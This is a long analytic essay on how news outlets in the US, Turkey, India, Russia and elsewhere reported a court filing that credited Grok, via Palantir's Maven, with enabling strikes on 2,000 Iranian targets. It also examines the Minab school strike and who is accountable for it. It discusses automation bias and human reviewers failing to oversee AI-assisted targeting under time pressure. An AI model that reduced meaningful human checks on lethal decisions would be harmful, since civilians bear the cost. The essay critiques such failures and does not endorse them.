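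Reports that the military used Grok to fire missiles changed the claim from Grok helping with the strikes to Grok controlling them, because the wording suggests that the software was part of the firing mechanism. According to public accounts, a person orders the strike in Maven, and nothing Stanley is known to have written connects Grok to a launcher or to weapon guidance.

A reader who saw only the headline would have got a false idea of what the software does, and some later writers repeated that idea in stronger terms. The Independent did explain further down that such AI products "do not explicitly create targets" but help to identify points of interest. An editor could fairly reply that "used" need not mean Grok carried out the strikes, and that headlines have no room to describe Maven. The government's own word, "enabled", is nearly as vague.

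Control Plane first said that Grok had "helped" to bomb Iran, then said later in the same article that the chatbot had "directed live munitions". The Debrief quoted Stanley's sentence in full, but cited The Independent for the claim that the administration had confirmed the use of Musk's AI "to control U.S. weapons". The Independent had made the looser claim that the government was using it to bomb Iran. Attack of the Fanboy, drawing on The Hill, said the Pentagon had used Grok to "coordinate a massive military strike".

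The Hill's article also contains the best evidence against its own headline. Fields quoted a passage in which Stanley listed functions tailored to the military, including planning workflows, writing reports, predicting supply needs, "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning" (testing plans by thinking as the enemy would), personnel management and medical supply lines. The list is one of the most detailed public accounts of what the Grok Gov Model does, and it does not include firing weapons. Planning and the analysis of enemy positions could affect who is attacked, but the other functions are mostly headquarters office work.

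### Tracing the copies

Small errors and differences in quotation show where several outlets got their material. Stanley wrote of munitions deployed "to 2,000 distinct targets". The Independent replaced "to" with "at" inside the quotation marks, presumably because munitions are fired at targets. The same misquotation appears in The American Bazaar, whose opening closely follows The Independent's, and in Wilkins's Futurism article, *The US Military Has Been Using Elon Musk’s Grok AI*.

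Wired made a different mistake, reporting that four AI models were suited to classified networks. The memorandum's figure was three; four was its figure for national security work in general. The Decoder, an AI news site based in Germany, repeated Wired's mistake and attributed the figure to Stanley. Gizmodo cited Wired for the number of turbines but gave both model figures correctly, so its reporter had probably read the memorandum as well.

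The placement of one phrase shows which reporters quoted the lawyers' memorandum and which had the text of Stanley's declaration. In the memorandum, the lawyers moved "during Operation Epic Fury" to the front of the sentence and marked the gap with dots. Kolodny's quotation for CNBC lacks the phrase at the same point, so it came from the memorandum, and Kolodny correctly attributed the claim to the Justice Department. Fields quoted the phrase where Stanley had put it, and must have worked from the declaration or from someone else's copy of it. Yet Fields reported that Stanley "wrote that the chatbot" had enabled the strikes, although it was the lawyers who had made the chatbot the subject of the sentence.

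Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, combined the two documents in the same way. This is a more serious error than a loose headline, because readers reasonably expect the words around a quotation to identify what the speaker was talking about. It is also an easy error to make, because anyone who had read the memorandum first would have expected Stanley's sentence to mention Grok, and it does, at the end.

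### Why "admits" and "let slip" mislead

On the morning of 17 June, a short bulletin in The Independent, *Pentagon admits using Elon Musk’s chatbot to launch strikes on Iran* (2026), presented the disclosure as a confession. It also said that Stanley had called Grok "instrumental in firing" the munitions, but the word "instrumental" doesn't appear in any quotation from the declaration. Wilkins wrote that Stanley had "let slip" the use of Grok.

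Stanley deliberately cited the strikes to praise Grok, and the government's lawyers repeated the claim in their memorandum. The Justice Department also issued a press release about its intervention. In a statement quoted by C4ISRNET, Adam Gustafson, a senior official in the department's environment division, said the government would "not sit idly by" while private groups used environmental law to undermine national security.

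The word "admits" is partly defensible in the weaker sense of "confirms". Officials had not previously named Grok in connection with the bombing, and a pollution case was an odd place to do so. Control Plane said the disclosure was made "almost in passing", which is fair because the filing was mainly about the Clean Air Act.

People tend to believe an admission because it harms the person who makes it. Stanley's statement helped the side he was supporting, so he may have exaggerated Grok's part. Headlines that presented the claim as a confession made it seem more credible than it was, and drew attention away from the possibility that Grok had done very little in those four days.

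### Reports that kept the limits in view

AFP's report was the most careful of the early ones that led with the strikes. The version Space War carried kept Maven as the subject of the sentence about 2,000 targets, but dropped the words "frontier workflows". It added that Claude had come first and that in March the government had acknowledged still using Claude in the war. AFP did not ask whether Grok had been ready by 28 February, but it gave readers enough information to raise the question. Its one obvious mistake was to call the government's civil lawyers "federal prosecutors".

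eWeek, which based its article on AFP's, chose a stronger headline and left its caveat, that the filing did not show Grok acting on its own, to the text. It also told readers that "according to the documents" the government had ended its contracts with Anthropic in February. AFP had supplied that history as its own background.

Common Dreams misstated the subject of Stanley's declaration and wrote in its opening that Grok had helped to carry out attacks, but it also pointed out that Stanley had identified none of the 2,000 targets. It recalled that more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth in March whether AI had picked out the Minab school, which could not be determined from the declaration.

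Military Times published the most restrained account a week after the filing. Its reporter Daniel Terrill wrote that the military had used Grok to "help deploy" the munitions, and he didn't claim to know how. But he stated as fact that the 96 hours were the first four days of combat, which is a likely inference.

The more careful reports did not replace the less careful ones. On 18 June, two days after AFP's report, *US Military Used Musk’s Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran* (Sheera, 2026) still attributed the claim about firing missiles to "a top defence official". No outlet is known to have corrected its account of what Grok did. Mississippi Today's update note of 16 June mentions only added comments from the NAACP. The people best placed to demand a correction had little reason to, since a larger role for Grok made the government's argument look stronger.

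### What the government and the companies told reporters

xAI and its parent, SpaceX, told reporters almost nothing. Neither xAI nor the Justice Department immediately replied to Taft, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Kolodny. SpaceX did not respond to Daly and Condon, who instead repeated its earlier statement that it complied fully with the law. The Independent said it had contacted xAI about the turbines and reported no reply. SpaceX had listed its shares on 12 June, three days before the filing, and newly listed companies are often cautious about public statements. That may explain the silence, though xAI had said little about its military work before then either.

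On 16 June, the Justice Department told the Associated Press that the Pentagon was one of many federal agencies that use AI, and that private environmental lawsuits could threaten "technological growth, American energy independence and national security". Its statement did not address what Grok had done in Iran. Because the Environmental Protection Agency was not a party to the case, it referred questions to the Justice Department.

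The reports contain no new explanation from the Pentagon. According to Common Dreams, the Pentagon had said early in the war that AI tools helped staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders could decide faster. The Pentagon was describing decision support and did not name a model. Wilkins recalled that when Futurism asked about Claude and the Minab school, military officials refused to say whether Claude had played a part.

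Musk and Palantir do not appear to have commented that week, and no request for comment appears in the reports. Palantir's silence leaves the larger gap in the public record, because the company built Maven and would know when its engineers connected Grok to the system and which workflows used it.

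## Gizmodo's charge that "AI-first" warfare leaves no one to blame

The early news reports were about what Grok had done in Iran, or what xAI's turbines were doing in Mississippi. Gizmodo, which had covered the filing cautiously on 16 June, then ran an essay about who would answer for the deaths. The writer of Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death* accepted The Independent's claim that the military had used Grok to fire the missiles. The argument built on it has four premises and a conclusion:

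1. In January Hegseth promised an "AI-first" military, and within six months he had delivered one.
2. This hasty change has already killed civilians, above all at the school in Minab.
3. Once investigators had found the United States responsible for Minab, officials shifted the blame to outdated data and to Claude.
4. The government has not changed course since, and its use of Grok extends the same pattern.
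5. The government is therefore preparing the public for a world in which nobody can hold the powerful responsible for the deaths they cause.

The conclusion is partly a prediction. The writer admits that nobody yet knows where Grok "sent those 2,000 missiles", and describes a future in which AI "could autonomously do the dirty work" while the people who allow it keep a clear conscience. The essay ends with Musk's response to an article in The Verge that called him a killer. He posted that if he were one, the site's staff would be dead. The writer doubts that Musk could kill anyone face to face, and asks whether that will still matter once software can do the killing.

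The Minab strike is the only one in Iran that the writer describes, so the argument depends heavily on what happened there. The writer also prematurely treated the war as over, counting 108 days to a memorandum of understanding on 15 June. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that Iran was still striking US forces in the region.

### What Hegseth ordered in January

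Hegseth set out the "AI-first" policy in a six-page strategy memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026) and gave a speech three days later. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists two more memoranda also dated 9 January. In the strategy memorandum, Hegseth tells every part of the military to redesign its work as if today's AI had existed when people first planned it.

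Hegseth also starts seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One is the GenAI.mil platform. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The description of Agent Network comes closest to the future Gizmodo fears, although Hegseth says the project is for battle management and decision support.

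Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI system does what people intend. He wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He tells officials to remove obstacles in areas including "test and evaluation and certification", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Contracts for AI must permit "any lawful use", the standard Anthropic rejected.

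He has reason to hurry, because commercial models improve so quickly that troops using last year's version have a worse tool, and a newer model may make fewer mistakes. But a month is a short time to learn how a new model fails.

Hegseth uses the word "accountable" only for the people who must deliver the software. He requires monthly reports on how fast the department adopts AI, and asks for measures of use and "mission impact". He doesn't mention civilian casualties or say who answers for a mistaken strike, though the classified annexes may. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't tell whether its tools "are making things better or worse" if it doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI.

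The memorandum cannot explain much of what happened at Minab, because Hegseth signed it only seven weeks before the war. He gave the seven projects six months to produce a first demonstration, and Palantir had built Maven and connected Claude to it well before the memorandum. Gizmodo therefore credits the policy with older work when it claims that he had "made good on that promise" by June. The memorandum does show the attitude of the department's leaders just before the war.

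Some people close to the military shared part of Gizmodo's concern. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano argued that the strategy and the planned adoption of Grok amounted to "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

### The strike on 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. When news of the war reached the school that morning, the staff dismissed the pupils and called their parents. According to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, many parents said they had half an hour or less before the missiles hit.

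Accounts differ on the timing and number of missiles. A teacher who survived said the first hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. The provincial governor gave a time of about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars records at least two missiles, while Just Security, a legal and national security site, counts three on the compound. Just Security also reports that after the first impact the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. Moving them would have taken longer than the interval the teacher remembered.

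The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. The official Iranian count of the dead includes 120 pupils, 73 of them boys.

Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to more than 180. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths, the number Gizmodo later used, and Michigan Public (2026) at least 165. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some outlets took as the total number of people killed. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported it as the number of children and added 14 adults. That count may explain totals near 180, such as the one in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

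On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official death toll to 156. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. Airwars has since identified at least 157 victims by name, 123 of them children. These later figures are the most reliable because they are based on names and, in many cases, DNA tests. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman had said that about 40 percent of the bodies were initially unidentifiable, so early lists may have counted some people twice. Gizmodo's figure of 175 was out of date by June, but the correction doesn't affect its argument.

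### Why the missiles hit a school

The school's land had once belonged to the base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and posted regularly on social media.

An American analyst noticed years before the war that the site had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, because the military's systems did not share information. US databases still listed the site as military.

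In September, Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, and its account is the fullest. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells it at length. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline is misleading because AI was only one of several causes the officials gave. But *Minab School Strike*, Shrivastav's summary in India's Free Press Journal, gives the same main findings: outdated intelligence, reliance on AI, a rushed process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

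According to Erfan, Hegseth's orders had reduced those teams by about 90 percent across the department. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Maven had meanwhile cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

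In July, Cohen reported that military databases marked intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

This is hard to reconcile with Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which reported that reviewers working from the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. Both accounts may be partly right. A reviewer can learn little about any one building from a warning that covers many records, but the warning is a reason for a commander to order fresh checks. Someone comparing old and new satellite photographs could have seen the wall and the separate entrance.

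Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on precision warfare and civilian harm until 2025, says old imagery is common in targeting. He told The Intercept (2026) that a picture from an intelligence agency is only the start of a targeter's work, and called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

On this evidence, Gizmodo is largely right about the haste. Commanders hurried, and people died because nobody made checks the military could have made. Gizmodo's case is weaker when it blames the haste on an "AI-first" policy. Maven made the pace possible, but commanders decided how many targets to strike on the first day, and Hegseth had cut the civilian protection teams the year before he announced the policy.

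### What the Pentagon has not published

The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". O'Connor reported that by 26 November the Pentagon had still not released the findings. The United States has gone no further in public than Cooper's testimony that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

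The military also skipped a standard review, according to Cohen. After a notable strike, analysts usually assess the damage in three stages. The first two, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, a full study of all the relevant intelligence. One source said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, including material that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes.

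A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. He said the Pentagon wanted an officer from outside Central Command to investigate, and that inquiry replaced the third stage. He attributed the delay after April to failures that went back years and needed more study. These are reasonable grounds for an independent inquiry and some delay, but a poor reason to publish nothing for seven months after the findings arrived.

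The public therefore still does not know several facts that matter to Gizmodo's argument: who approved the strike, how long anyone spent reviewing it, what Maven displayed about the site, and whether a language model ever handled the record.

### Whether Claude "ordered" the strike

Gizmodo's writer says officials blamed the outdated data that Claude "used to order the strike". No known evidence supports the claim that Claude ordered it, and according to every public account of Maven, a person gives the order. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that the software in use that day included Claude.

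Klare provides the strongest evidence that AI had some part in choosing the target. He says a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had ended up on "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". But he still calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and the phrase could refer to algorithms in Maven other than Grok.

The Decoder goes further and credits Claude, running inside Maven, with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about that many targets in total that day, so Claude would have had to suggest nearly every one. The Justice Department's lawyers made a similar leap when they credited Grok with the 2,000.

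No known report ties Grok to the Minab strike, and a link is unlikely because the strike came on the first day of the war, when Claude was almost certainly Maven's main language model. But the Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Grok enabled all 2,000 strikes described in the Stanley declaration, and those probably include the one on the compound at Minab. The declaration's 96 hours almost certainly began on 28 February, and its 2,000 targets match Central Command's count of everything US forces struck in the first four days. If the compound was among those targets, either Grok enabled that strike too or the lawyers overstated its role.

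### Where officials and companies placed the blame

Gizmodo's premise that blame passed to software can be checked against what people said at the time. ProPublica recorded President Trump's first explanation, and The New York Times (2026) reported the first findings of the military inquiry. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

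| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | Where they placed responsibility | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Trump | Iran | ProPublica |
| 11 March | Unnamed US officials | Old data and "human error in wartime" | The New York Times |
| June | Amodei | An unnamed person who made the final decision | Amnesty International USA |
| July | Trump | Possibly old intelligence or a mistake by US forces | Cohen |
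| September | Officials involved in the inquiry | Old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Erfan |
| September | Palantir | Not its software, and the data were not its job | Erfan |

When Gizmodo's essay appeared in June, no official in this record had blamed Claude. Trump had blamed Iran, and the officials who spoke to The New York Times had said new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Over-reliance on AI became part of the public account only in September, as a criticism of the people who relied on it. The essay's premise is wrong as a description of what officials said.

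The essay's larger complaint still holds despite the error, because none of these people accepted responsibility or named anyone who should. Blaming "human error" without naming anyone gives the families no more than blaming "computer error" would. Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had still made no official statement on the strike four and a half months later.

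### Whether AI is what prevents accountability

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by three researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, offers the best reply to Gizmodo. It argues that automation does not remove accountability, and that commanders and analysts would still have to answer for a mistaken strike even if a machine carried it out without an explicit human decision. It regards Minab as a human error, caused by careless intelligence work and probably made worse by the cuts to civilian protection. Lawfare published a similar argument, that the military has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. Its contributors add that AI spreads the effects of bad data at "unprecedented speed and scale".

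Cohen's reporting supports RUSI's position. If senior commanders overrode warnings to save time, particular people made a decision that led to the strike, and their colleagues know who they are. Their identities are hidden because the Pentagon has refused to publish the findings, not because the military used software.

Gizmodo's writer could have made the argument more strongly by pointing out that many people contributed to the strike and each can blame someone else. They include whoever kept the 2019 note out of the main database [the year appears in retellings of Bloomberg's account], the officials who cut the civilian protection teams, the commanders who bypassed the warnings, and the staff who trusted Maven to catch old data. Adding a software supplier and a model supplier gives everyone two more parties to blame. RUSI's researchers concede that attribution is difficult when tasks are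 fast, complex and partly automated.

But this problem is older than AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, when there was virtually no AI.

Software might even make it easier to assign responsibility. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) reports supporters' argument that these systems hold large amounts of data that investigators can record and audit. If Maven keeps such records, they could show who approved a target and what was on the screen when they did. But the records would help only people with permission to read them, and in the Minab case only a handful of officers have had it.

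Courts might also assign blame, though that is a distant possibility. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo considers whether commanders can be criminally responsible for a mistaken strike. War crimes cases usually depend on what the accused knew or intended, so the bypassed warnings could matter far more than the software. According to Shrivastav, a UN inquiry said the attack may have been a war crime.

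### "A human made that final call"

Officials and companies have mostly answered such criticism by saying that people make the decisions. Cooper said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. In September, Pentagon officials repeated that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises further Bloomberg reporting.

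Amodei said that the Minab strike had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". In the same interview he said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. His statement must therefore rest on how the system is meant to work. That may be enough to answer the narrow question of whether Claude acted as an autonomous weapon. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting blame to an unnamed "human".

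According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir never designed Maven to check the age of intelligence, the software worked as intended, and the problem is that some users thought it did more.

Their mistake closely matches a type of automation bias called an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because a machine raised no alarm. At Minab, staff reportedly took the lack of an alert from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. Researchers distinguish this from an error of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice. Most public worry about AI targeting concerns errors of commission, such as an officer approving a bad recommendation.

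A human decision offers little protection in that situation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. The report that Maven had reduced hours of checking to minutes is better evidence of this than the average pace of one target every 2.9 minutes, which can't prove it because many teams work at once. But nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they rejected one, so the size of the effect in Iran is unknown.

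Officials are right that people decide, but that also makes those people responsible for their choices. Maven saved commanders a great deal of time, and they used it on more targets when they could have used some of it for checking. There is a military case for that choice on the first day of a war, when destroying air defences and missile launchers quickly can save American lives. The case is much weaker for a building whose record was years old and that nobody had recently checked.

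After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The changes suggest that such a check was technically possible earlier, though they are not an admission of fault, since companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause. They may also strengthen the habit of trusting records, which failed at Minab, because staff who know that Maven looks for old records have more reason to trust one it has not flagged. Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases.

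### Pollution at home and bombing abroad

Two other commentators focused more on the lawsuit. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, described Grok as Claude's "partner in crime" and argued that the US war effort now had two fronts: the government was bombing Iranians with Grok's help while defending, at home, the company that polluted the air of largely Black and working-class communities near its data centres. Unlike Gizmodo's argument, this one does not depend on who gave the orders at Minab. But Wilkins also listed the school among targets that the Pentagon had used language models to identify, then reported a few lines later that officials would not say whether Claude had been involved.

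*Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran* (Stanciuc, 2026), a commentary published by The Next Web on 17 June, focused on where the disclosure appeared. "The venue is the whole story," Stanciuc wrote. She argued that a government official had revealed the military use of a consumer AI product to keep a data centre running, not to inform the public. Stanley was describing the government versions of Grok, but Stanciuc's main point holds even if Grok did almost nothing in Iran. The Pentagon would not tell Congress or the press what AI had done at Minab, yet it volunteered an account of AI's success in the same campaign when a supplier needed help in court.

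## How the story was told in Turkey, Greece, India and elsewhere

Few editors outside the United States argued about the disclosure as Stanciuc did. Most printed another organisation's account, usually on 17 June, and added little. In 25 articles from 13 countries and territories, the differences depend more on the source the editor copied than on the editor's country. Eleven repeat or rework the report by the French agency AFP, and a twelfth probably does. Two come from The Independent, and one each from the Turkish state agency Anadolu, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the American site Common Dreams.

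Only four of the 25 items in the sample are not in English. English-language outlets can reprint an English agency text without translating it, so the sample probably exaggerates AFP's influence. It is also far too small to show what Turks, Indians or Iranians thought of the news.

### Eight copies of one AFP report

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed AFP's report almost unchanged, in 13 short paragraphs. Two other Pakistani outlets, The Express Tribune and Geo News, also ran it. So did India's Deccan Chronicle, Turkey's Hürriyet Daily News, the Oman Observer, the Maldivian site see.mv and Lebanon's L'Orient Today, which titled it *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*. The Deccan Chronicle posted it about seven and a half hours after the Oman Observer.

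AFP's report mistakenly called the government's civil lawyers "federal prosecutors", and outlets in Pakistan, India, Turkey, Oman and Lebanon that copied the report repeated the phrase. Readers there could easily have taken a pollution lawsuit for a criminal case.

The AFP text these papers ran, as Dawn printed it, also mentions neither the Minab school nor any civilian deaths. AFP had a fair reason to leave out the school, since nothing Stanley is known to have written refers to it. But anyone who relied on one of these papers would have read about the 2,000 targets without learning that the campaign had killed children.

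Editors made their own choices mainly in the subheading. The Deccan Chronicle used it to mention the gas turbines, and Geo News used it to mention Project Maven. The Express Tribune reported that Claude had been the programme's first model, which is the most useful of these details for judging the claim about Grok. These choices don't suggest a national point of view, and the two Pakistani outlets picked different facts.

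L'Orient Today introduced a new error. AFP had written that "the project's Maven Smart Systems" enabled the strikes. Someone took the sentence out of the article, which left it unclear what "the project" was, and changed the phrase to "Grok's Maven Smart Systems". Palantir built Maven, and Grok is only one of the models available in it. The change credited Grok with the strikes, as the Justice Department's lawyers had done.

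The Oman Observer left out AFP's opening sentence, so its article starts with "The June 15 brief" and readers don't learn whose brief it was until the next paragraph. They learn only from the headline that Grok had a part in the strikes.

### Turkey

The three Turkish articles differ partly because they reached their editors by different routes. Hürriyet Daily News, which publishes in English, posted AFP's report at 9:45 a.m. on 17 June. It cut the description of Musk as a trillionaire and the paragraph giving each side's argument in a lawsuit over gas turbines. In that paragraph, the NAACP said the turbines polluted mostly Black neighbourhoods, and xAI replied that they were exempt from regulation because they were temporary and mobile. Readers still learned that an organisation defending Black Americans' rights was suing over the turbines, but not why, or how xAI defended itself. An editor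 may have made the cuts only to save space.

Haberler's *Pentagon* (2026), a Turkish-language report, appeared less than two hours later. Its full headline means "Pentagon: Elon Musk's AI System Was Used in the Iran Attacks". According to the summary, the US Defense Department announced that Grok had "helped" to direct munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Helped" is closer to Stanley's declaration than the lawyers' "enabled" is. "Announced" is less accurate because it suggests that the department made a public statement, when the claim was evidence in a lawsuit.

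The third, Haber7's *Elon Musk'ın Grok'u İran saldırılarında aktif rol oynadı* (2026), is a photo gallery published that afternoon and credited to The Independent. The headline translates as "Elon Musk's Grok played an active role in the Iran attacks". In the captions, the writer used *öne sürdü* ("put forward") and *iddia etti* ("claimed"), which Turkish reporters commonly use for unproven statements.

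A different verb ending could have conveyed that caution in the Turkish headline. *Oynadı* presents the event as fact, while *oynamış* would have marked it as something the writer had heard from others. Headline writers seldom use the second form, so its absence is not a sign of bad faith.

Haber7's captions use "claimed", a more sceptical wording than that of its source, The Independent, which had treated the disclosure as an admission. The word suits testimony given for one side of a lawsuit.

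Anadolu's account also reached Indonesia, where the site VOI cited it on 20 June in *Pentagon Reveals Elon Musk's Artificial Intelligence Used in Iran War Operations*. VOI wrote that the Maven "workflow" helped US forces to deploy the munitions. AFP had left out the word "workflow", so Anadolu had probably seen a fuller quotation of Stanley's sentence. If VOI repeated Anadolu's account faithfully, Turkey's state agency described the declaration more exactly than AFP did, although VOI also called the statement an "admission".

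Turkey borders Iran, but none of the three Turkish articles mentions a Turkish interest in the matter in its headline or opening lines. Hürriyet Daily News does not mention one later in its article either.

### Greece and Cyprus

No article about the disclosure from a Greek outlet is known. Searches in Greek found none, but they may have missed some coverage.

The nearest example is from Cyprus and in English. SigmaLive's *Pentagon report ties Grok AI to strikes in Iran* credits AFP as reported by the French newspaper Le Monde, so it is at least a third-hand account of the filing. The text correctly describes a court document written to defend the turbines, but the headline calls it a "Pentagon report", which sounds like the result of an official inquiry. Stanley was giving evidence for one side of a court case and had not been asked to investigate what Grok did.

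### India

The Indian articles vary more than those from any other country. They range from the Deccan Chronicle's plain agency copy to a Hindi report of 17 June from the business news site Moneycontrol Hindi. The report's headline opens with "2,000 bombs in 96 hours" and continues, "Musk's Grok AI wreaked havoc in Iran!" It adds that the Pentagon's revelation has caused an uproar.

The Hindi headline presents Grok itself as wreaking the havoc. The summary beneath it is less extreme, saying that the US military did the bombing "with the help of this dangerous AI tool". It describes the targets as hit *chun-chunkar*, a phrase for picking things out one by one, which suggests a careful selection that Stanley's declaration does not establish. The English words in the page's web address are more restrained still, saying that Grok helped the US military hit 2,000 targets.

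Moneycontrol probably worked from AFP's report, because its page's keywords include Claude's terminated contract and SpaceX's record share sale, both of which AFP mentioned as background. If so, Moneycontrol added the drama to the same text that the Deccan Chronicle printed plainly. Moneycontrol's English-language competitors reworked that text in other ways.

Oneindia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Used In US Military Operations Against Iran* is a sober rewrite of AFP's report. It avoids AFP's mistake about prosecutors by saying that "the government" submitted Stanley's testimony. But it introduces the Pentagon's break with Anthropic with the words "The filing also sheds light", which gives background that AFP had added itself the authority of a sworn document. eWeek had made the same mistake.

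Oneindia also printed a summary, which it labelled as AI-generated and reviewed by editors, that misdescribed the lawsuit. It states that Grok's use came out "during a lawsuit defending xAI's data centre operations". The NAACP's lawsuit attacks those operations, and the government defended them in its filing.

Outlook India added the most to AFP's material. It called the disclosure "a significant escalation" in the use of commercial AI on the battlefield and described a "rapid militarisation" of Silicon Valley, judgements that AFP had not made. AFP's mention of broad concerns about "AI's threats" became "existential threats". The article's opening summary refers to "Project Maven forces" launching munitions, as if Maven were a military unit.

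Outlook also oversimplifies the change of supplier, saying the government turned to xAI after other developers "balked" at fully automated warfare. xAI was already a Pentagon supplier, and had agreed to work on classified systems days before Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The dispute with Anthropic made xAI more important to the Pentagon. AFP's own summary, that the Pentagon "then turned" to Anthropic's competitors, could mislead readers in the same way.

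A fifth article, The Bridge Chronicle's explainer *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped the US Fire Over 2,000 Missiles*, reports that the Pentagon confirmed Grok's "direct role in targeting decisions" and said that Grok suggested targets while humans kept "final control". In the known passages of the declaration, Stanley says that Maven uses the model for targeting, among other purposes, but he doesn't describe Grok proposing targets or say who approved them. The article thus claims more than the evidence supports about both Grok's role and the human safeguards. Pentagon officials had said elsewhere that people make the final decisions, and the article may have merged those statements with the filing.

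These are all news reports and explainers. They show a wide range of editing habits, but not what Indian commentators thought.

### Russia and Iran

Governments that wanted to discredit the United States could easily use the story. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, was among the first to mention the missiles in a headline, and its report is the clearest example of political framing in the foreign coverage of the filing. But RT quoted Stanley's main clause accurately, with Maven's "frontier workflows" as the subject, while AFP had shortened the clause.

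RT framed the story through the material it added around the quotation. It recalled that Palantir had marketed its software as an "AI-powered kill chain", and quoted Karp as saying the company's purpose was "to scare enemies, and on occasion, kill them". Both details help readers understand who built Maven. RT then wrote that the Minab strike had killed "nearly 160 young schoolgirls", but the official Iranian total includes adults, and most of the pupils killed were boys.

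RT also made its claim about the data centres stronger. It first wrote that the US Department of War "casts" them as "battlefield infrastructure", then changed the verb to "has designated" in an updated version, *Musk’s Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (2026). No formal designation is known. Stanley had compared xAI's computing capacity to munitions production to show how much the military needed it.

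RT opens by turning that comparison into a demand that the data centres "must be treated like munitions production plants in future conflicts". A munitions plant is normally a lawful target in war, so a reader could conclude that an enemy may lawfully bomb xAI's data centres. RT does not draw that conclusion, but the question is practical because Iran had already struck commercial data centres in the Gulf.

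RT reported that Google and Anthropic had signed multibillion-dollar agreements to rent computing capacity from Musk's company, a fact that deserved more attention. In a shortage, xAI might have moved some of that capacity from commercial customers to the military, which weakens the argument that losing power in Southaven would harm the troops. RT did not look into whether the contracts or the technical setup would have prevented that. The agreements also meant that a supplier the Pentagon had shut out was a customer of the company whose power supply the government was defending.

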